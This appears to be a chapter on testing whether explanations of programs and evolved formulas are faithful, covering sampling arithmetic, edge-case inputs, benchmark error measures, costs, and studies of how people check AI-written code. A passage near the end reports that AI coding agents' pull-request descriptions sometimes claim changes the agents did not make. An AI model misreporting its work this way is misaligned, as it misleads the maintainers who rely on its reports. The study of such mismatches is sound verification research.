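A system can start with formal claims, prove them and then put them into English, rather than translating a finished explanation. *Viverra* (Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) does this for C programs. GPT-5.1 writes a program together with assertions about it, and model checkers look for runs that violate them. GPT-5.1 then turns the surviving assertions into comments in the code.

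Across 17 programs, the checkers proved 474 of 514 assertions without relying on other assertions. Checking a program took between 2.4 seconds and about 35 minutes. Of the 35 assertions that remained unproved, 14 were in a single program, where the checkers reported counterexamples that couldn't occur.

To keep checking manageable, GPT-5.1 first rewrites the program so that no loop runs more than five times. Wu and colleagues warn that an assertion proved for this smaller version can fail for the original. For example, a comment about sorting might be proved for short lists but not for long ones.

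They also tested whether the comments helped people. Online workers answered ten multiple-choice questions about the programs, and those who saw the comments were more accurate on eight. On one question, about the order in which a program prints its results, accuracy rose from 40% to 100%. But each question was based on a proved assertion, so the comments often gave the answer or something close to it. The study shows that people can use a relevant comment, but it doesn't show that they understood the rest of the program better.

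In its last step, Viverra uses a language model to word each comment, and nothing checks that the wording matches the assertion. For simple claims about a formula, a fixed template could supply the wording instead. Once a solver has proved that raising a raises f whenever b is below 4, ordinary code can fill in the template to produce "When b is below 4, raising a raises the output". TalkToGP similarly puts computed results into prewritten sentences.

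## How much testing is enough, and what it costs

A solver can determine whether a claim holds for every allowed input, but most of the checks in earlier sections run the program on a sample of inputs. How strongly a result with no errors supports the claim depends on the sample's size, how the tester chose it, and what counts as an error.

### What random inputs can miss

Suppose an explanation and its program disagree on a share p of the allowed inputs. One random input misses the disagreement with probability 1 − p, so n independent random inputs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The middle column below applies this to the 200 inputs that Mayrhuber and colleagues used to compare original and rebuilt formulas.

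| Share of inputs that differ | Chance that 200 random inputs all miss it | Inputs needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.004% | 59 |
| 1% | 13% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 82% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 98% | 29,956 |

The last column is close to 3/p. By the same arithmetic, if 200 random inputs reveal no difference, a tester can be 95% confident that p is below about 1.5%. There is little reason to stop at 200 for a formula, because an ordinary computer can evaluate a short one a million times in about a second. If a million inputs revealed no difference, the limit would fall to 0.0003%.

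The share p also depends on how the tester draws the inputs. In the earlier example, a careless simplification turns PT × NIQ / NIQ into PT, although the program returns 1 when the queue is empty. If the tester draws queue lengths evenly from 0 to 50, about 2% of the tests have an empty queue, whereas 30% of real decisions in a quiet workshop might involve one. The tester would probably find the error but think it rare, so a second test on inputs from actual use is worth running.

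### Inputs chosen on purpose

A few well-chosen inputs can reveal an error that hundreds of random ones miss. Suppose a program computes 2a − 0.502ab, where a and b range from 0 to 6, and the explanation rounds this to 2a − 0.5ab. The difference, 0.002ab, reaches 0.072 when both inputs are 6, just over the formula study's tolerance of about 0.063. It exceeds the tolerance only in that corner of the range, which holds 0.9% of the inputs, so a test of 200 random inputs has a 17% chance of missing the error.

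Testing the four corners finds the error every time. When both formulas contain only sums and products, and no variable is multiplied by itself, the largest gap between them is always at a corner. With k variables, there are 2^k corners, so 13 variables need only 8,192 tests for an exact answer.

Thresholds need their own tests. Suppose a scheduling rule treats operations with a processing time of 16 or more as long, but the explanation gives the cutoff as "more than 16". The two differ only at exactly 16. If processing times are whole numbers from 1 to 99, 200 random tests have a 13% chance of missing the difference. If times can be fractions, random tests will almost never find it. Software testers therefore try values just below, at and just above each threshold, which here are 15, 16 and 17.

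Testers should take thresholds from both the program and the explanation. For 2a − 0.4ab, the effect of a reverses when b passes 5. If the explanation puts the reversal at 4, a test at b = 4.5 will show the error, because raising a still raises the output there. Testers should also check zero denominators and the ends of each range. In the wine formula, the proline threshold changes with colour, so the tester has to try several values of colour and set proline just below and just above each one.

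Random testing is even weaker when the inputs are text. The function convert_to_idn mishandles web addresses that contain a password but no port number, and random strings would almost never form such an address. A person who reads the line that splits the address at its last colon can write a failing input in a minute.

### The error measure can hide a wrong description

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of more than 2,000 functions whose code is hidden from the language model being tested, so the model can't look up any thresholds. Instead, it chooses inputs, sees the outputs and then describes the function. For functions of numbers or text, it also writes code that should behave the same way.

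The best agent, which ran on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Descriptions tended to capture a function's overall behaviour and miss local details. For example, some of the numeric functions return random values near a fixed number inside an interval 5 to 20 units long, within a range of −128 to 128. Testing 52 random inputs leaves a 36% chance of missing a 5-unit interval, while spacing the 52 inputs 5 units apart removes that chance. The number of evenly spaced inputs needed grows quickly with the number of variables, reaching 140,608 for a function of three variables.

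FIND's own test for numeric functions can also miss local errors. It takes the average squared difference between the original function and the model's code, divides it by the average square of the original function's output, and passes the code if the result is below 0.1. All three descriptions below would pass. The second is a real answer from GPT-4, and the other two are made up.

| Function | Wrong description | FIND's error measure | Largest error |
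|---|---|---|---|
| x | Zero wherever x is between −59 and 59, otherwise x | 0.098 | 59 |
| Falls from 9.7 to 0.7 around x = 5.7 | Falls from 9.7 to 0.7 between −6 and 0 | About 0.04 | 9 |
| 100 + 0.1x | Always 100 | 0.005 | 12.8 |

The first description is wrong on about 46% of the range, but it passes because squaring gives most of the weight to the large outputs at the two ends, where the description is right. The third description passes because the measure divides by the size of the output, which is always near 100. The measure should divide by how much the output varies.

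GPT-4's mistaken description contradicted its own data. The model had run the function on every whole number from −50 to 50. At x = 5 the output was 8.05, but the description gives 0.7.

All three descriptions would fail if judged by the largest error, the measure Mayrhuber and colleagues used. But this measure can be too strict for functions with steep drops. If GPT-4 had centred the drop at 5.6 instead of 5.7, the largest error would have been about 0.5, more than five times the tolerance under the formula study's rule, though few readers would mind so small a shift. Reporting both the largest error and the share of inputs where the error exceeds the tolerance would distinguish a small shift in a threshold from a description that is wrong over half the range.

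The choice of test mattered as much for functions that change text, such as reversing a word and replacing a letter. When GPT-4's code had to give exactly the right output on ten test inputs, it succeeded for 23% of these functions. When a second model only had to use GPT-4's description to pick the right example out of three, it succeeded 82% of the time. The two wrong examples came from other functions, so even a vague description could often identify the right one.

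A similar test covered factual functions, such as one that returns each country's capital except in South America. It used ten questions, two of them about the exception, so a description that left out the exception could still get eight right.

These scores come from 2023 models and are a poor guide to what current models can do. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) uses more demanding questions to measure how well a language model can read a fitted model. Some require the language model to give the output for a given input, and others the input that would produce a given output. Such questions can test local details that a general description omits. The correct answers come either from running the fitted model or from the function that generated the data, but only answers from the fitted model are the right standard for faithfulness. For example, if the data came from 3x₀ + 2x₁ but the fitted model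 uses 2.9x₀, a faithful answer is based on 2.9.

### When a computer can compare two formulas exactly

For polynomials, which use only addition, subtraction and multiplication, a random test can be almost as good as a proof. If two polynomials are different and each variable takes a random value from a set of N numbers, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma limits the chance that they give the same result to at most d/N. Here d is the degree of the difference between the polynomials, meaning the largest number of variables multiplied together in any of its terms, counting repeats.

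The formulas 2a − 0.5ab and 2a − 0.4ab differ by 0.1ab, which has degree 2. If a and b are each drawn at random from a set of a million whole numbers, the chance that a single test fails to tell the formulas apart is at most two in a million. The chance that three independent tests all fail is below one in a hundred quadrillion.

The alternative is to multiply both formulas out and compare them term by term, which can be far slower. A product of 20 brackets, each the sum of two different variables, expands to 1,048,576 terms, but evaluating it at one point takes 20 additions and 19 multiplications.

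An identity test, which uses exact arithmetic, needs only one input to detect that 0.502 was rounded to 0.5, because the rounded and original formulas differ at nearly every input. A test that allows a tolerance could miss the rounding even with 200 inputs, because the formulas differ by more than the tolerance at only 0.9% of inputs. The identity test suits a reader who needs the exact formula, but it would reject every explanation that rounds a coefficient, even when the rounding is harmless.

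The lemma also doesn't cover programs that contain a minimum, a maximum or protected division. If a ranges from 0 to 6, max(a − 5.99, 0) is zero on 99.8% of the range, and there is a 72% chance that 200 random inputs would all miss the part where it isn't zero. One remedy is to split the program wherever it switches from one case to another and compare each case separately.

Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no procedure can decide, for every expression in a certain class, whether it always equals zero. The class includes expressions that combine numbers and a variable with addition, multiplication, sine, exponentials and absolute values. Two formulas are equivalent when their difference is always zero, so no software can compare all such formulas correctly. Many cases are still easy, such as checking that sin²x + cos²x equals 1. A checker for these formulas therefore needs three possible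 answers: same, different and unknown.

Ordinary code, which can contain loops, is even harder to check. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether a given claim about its behaviour is true, unless the claim holds for all programs or for none. But many evolved rules have no loops and take whole numbers from limited ranges. A rule with three inputs from 1 to 99 has only 970,299 possible input combinations, so a computer can try them all.

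### What the checks cost to run

Most of the cost of the round trip comes from the language model. Mayrhuber and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on an ordinary computer, where the average run took 316 seconds:

| Data set | Nodes in the formula | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman #2 | 3 | 143 s |
| Synthetic trigonometric | 5–17 | 267 s |
| Diabetes | 9–13 | 311 s |
| Synthetic polynomial | 7 | 332 s |
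| Friedman #1 | 12–17 | 529 s |

The 250 runs took about 22 hours in total, and individual runs took between 69 and 859 seconds. Each extra level of detail added 60 to 105 seconds, because the model had to write a new explanation and then rebuild the formula from it. Comparing the formulas on a million inputs instead of 200 would have added only about a second to each comparison, so the small sample is hard to justify by the time it saved.

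Mutation tests take people's time instead. A model can write the two summaries quickly, but Khatib and colleagues had people judge whether the summaries revealed the change. They rejected automatic scores based on shared words because two correct summaries can be worded very differently. Of the 624 pairs, 324 had two judges and the rest had one, so the study needed 948 judgements. At two minutes each, those would take nearly 32 hours.

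Formal checks take a lot of work to set up, but little additional work for each claim. Gross and Spieker needed a complete model of a workshop, with the probability of every outcome, before they could grade any answers about it. For a formula, most of that work is already done. The tester has to add the input ranges and the program's rules for cases such as division by zero, and can then check many claims against the same model. Computing time can still vary widely. In Viverra, it ranged from a few seconds to more than half an hour per program.

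### How long people take, and how often they skip it

Two experiments from 2026 indicate roughly how long careful reading takes. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) asked 35 people to compare short Java methods with plain-language descriptions and mark the errors. The researchers planted four errors in each method the participant had written, alone or with a chatbot, and five in each unfamiliar method.

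| Code | Average time | Errors found | Markings that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 2 min 3 s | 88.5% | 2.4% |
| Produced by the participant with a chatbot | 2 min 33 s | 80.0% | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 4 min 8 s | 66.9% | 12.7% |

The task in the last row is the closest to checking an explanation of an evolved program, which no person wrote. People spent four minutes on a single method and still missed a third of the errors. They knew there were errors to find, so they might well do worse in ordinary work.

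In the other experiment, reported in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions with assertions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written about the functions' results. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. They took 123 seconds on average when they spotted an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted one.

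Some of the assertions came with a comment explaining them in plain language. An accurate comment added about 20 seconds and did not make the judgements significantly more accurate. When the comment left out a condition, accuracy was 54%, compared with 63% without any comment, yet confidence was higher by a statistically significant amount. Accuracy differed significantly only between incomplete and accurate comments.

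One of the functions returns the items that two lists share, without duplicates. The incorrect assertion requires the result to keep duplicates from the first list, and only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the error. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function returns [1], but the assertion requires [1, 1]. Running the function with the assertion on this input would have revealed the error in a fraction of a second.

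Outside experiments, many people don't check AI-written code closely. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*. Before running AI-written code, 25.0% said they read every line, 44.8% said they read it but expect to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% said they skim it or run it straight away. The share who read every line was 10–13% among people with up to seven years of programming experience and at least 50% among those with more. In interviews by Oertel and colleagues, ten people admitted checking the chatbot's code only superficially.

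Scientists who program mostly run the code. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 506 researchers' accounts of a recent task, which they had collected in mid-2025:

| How the researcher checked the AI's work | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Used a set of tests | 2.8% |
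| Asked the AI to explain the code | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague | 2.0% |

Researchers could name several methods or none, and some surely did more than they mentioned. Their confidence in their checking was not reliably related to the method they reported. Asking the AI for an explanation is the weakest option in the table if nobody checks the explanation. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) calls judging generated code by a generated explanation circular, since the same misunderstanding can affect both.

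These surveys asked about checking code, not explanations. The best large-scale evidence on explanations comes from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) used an automatic score to compare 23,247 changes by AI agents with the agents' own descriptions, and flagged 1.7% as badly mismatched. In a smaller, hand-labelled set, the most common fault was claiming a change that the agent had not made.

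Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the flagged changes and 80.0% of the others. Accepted changes took an average of 55.8 hours to merge if they were flagged and 16.0 hours if they were not. Gong and colleagues describe the difference of about 40 hours as wasted, but this is elapsed time, and nobody may have been reviewing the changes for most of it. The comparison is also observational. In validation, about a quarter of the score's warnings were wrong, and it missed 45% of the real mismatches.

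*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) gives a better measure of how much reviewing time extra AI output can take up. In its randomised trial from late 2024, reviewers who saw AI-suggested fixes spent 5.5% longer looking at each change, apparently because they felt responsible for checking the suggestions too. Hiding the fixes until a reviewer asked for them removed the increase. The trial didn't test explanations, but they could add to reviewers' work in the same way.

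### When reading the program is cheaper

Reading a formula as short as x₁x₂ is clearly faster than testing an explanation of it. The formula has three nodes, and anyone who knows what the two variables stand for can understand it in seconds. The explanation "The output is x₁ times x₂" is longer than the formula, and its round trip took more than two minutes on average. A sentence about what the variables mean could still help, but a round trip can't check that sentence.

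A deeply nested rule, by contrast, is much easier to test than to work out by reading. To see that a machine's waiting time hardly matters in EvoSpeak's rule i4, a reader has to spot the parts that cancel and work out what is left, and a slip at any step leads to the wrong answer. To test the claim that waiting time matters, a tester changes it from 5 to 500, leaves everything else alone and compares the scores, which stay the same in this case and in thousands of others.

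Checking a complete explanation of a nested rule takes more work than checking one claim. Rule i3 contains six different minimums and maximums, each of which can return either argument. That allows up to 64 combinations, although some can't occur. An explanation may be right for one combination and wrong for another, and a random sample may contain few examples of the rarer ones. Software can record which combinations the tests have reached, and a solver can look for inputs that reach the others.

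Whether an explanation is worth checking also depends on how many people will read it. Suppose a nested rule takes 20 minutes to read, its explanation takes 1 minute, and checking the explanation takes an hour. Each reader who uses the explanation saves 19 minutes, so the check saves time overall if at least four people use it. If a rule is quicker to read than its explanation, the check won't save time however many readers there are.

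Readers who can't understand the code depend on an explanation that someone else has checked. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), beginners understood code written by a language model in only 52 of 160 tasks, half of which used faulty code. But a reader who only wants to know which of two jobs a rule will pick can run the rule on those jobs without reading the formula or the explanation.
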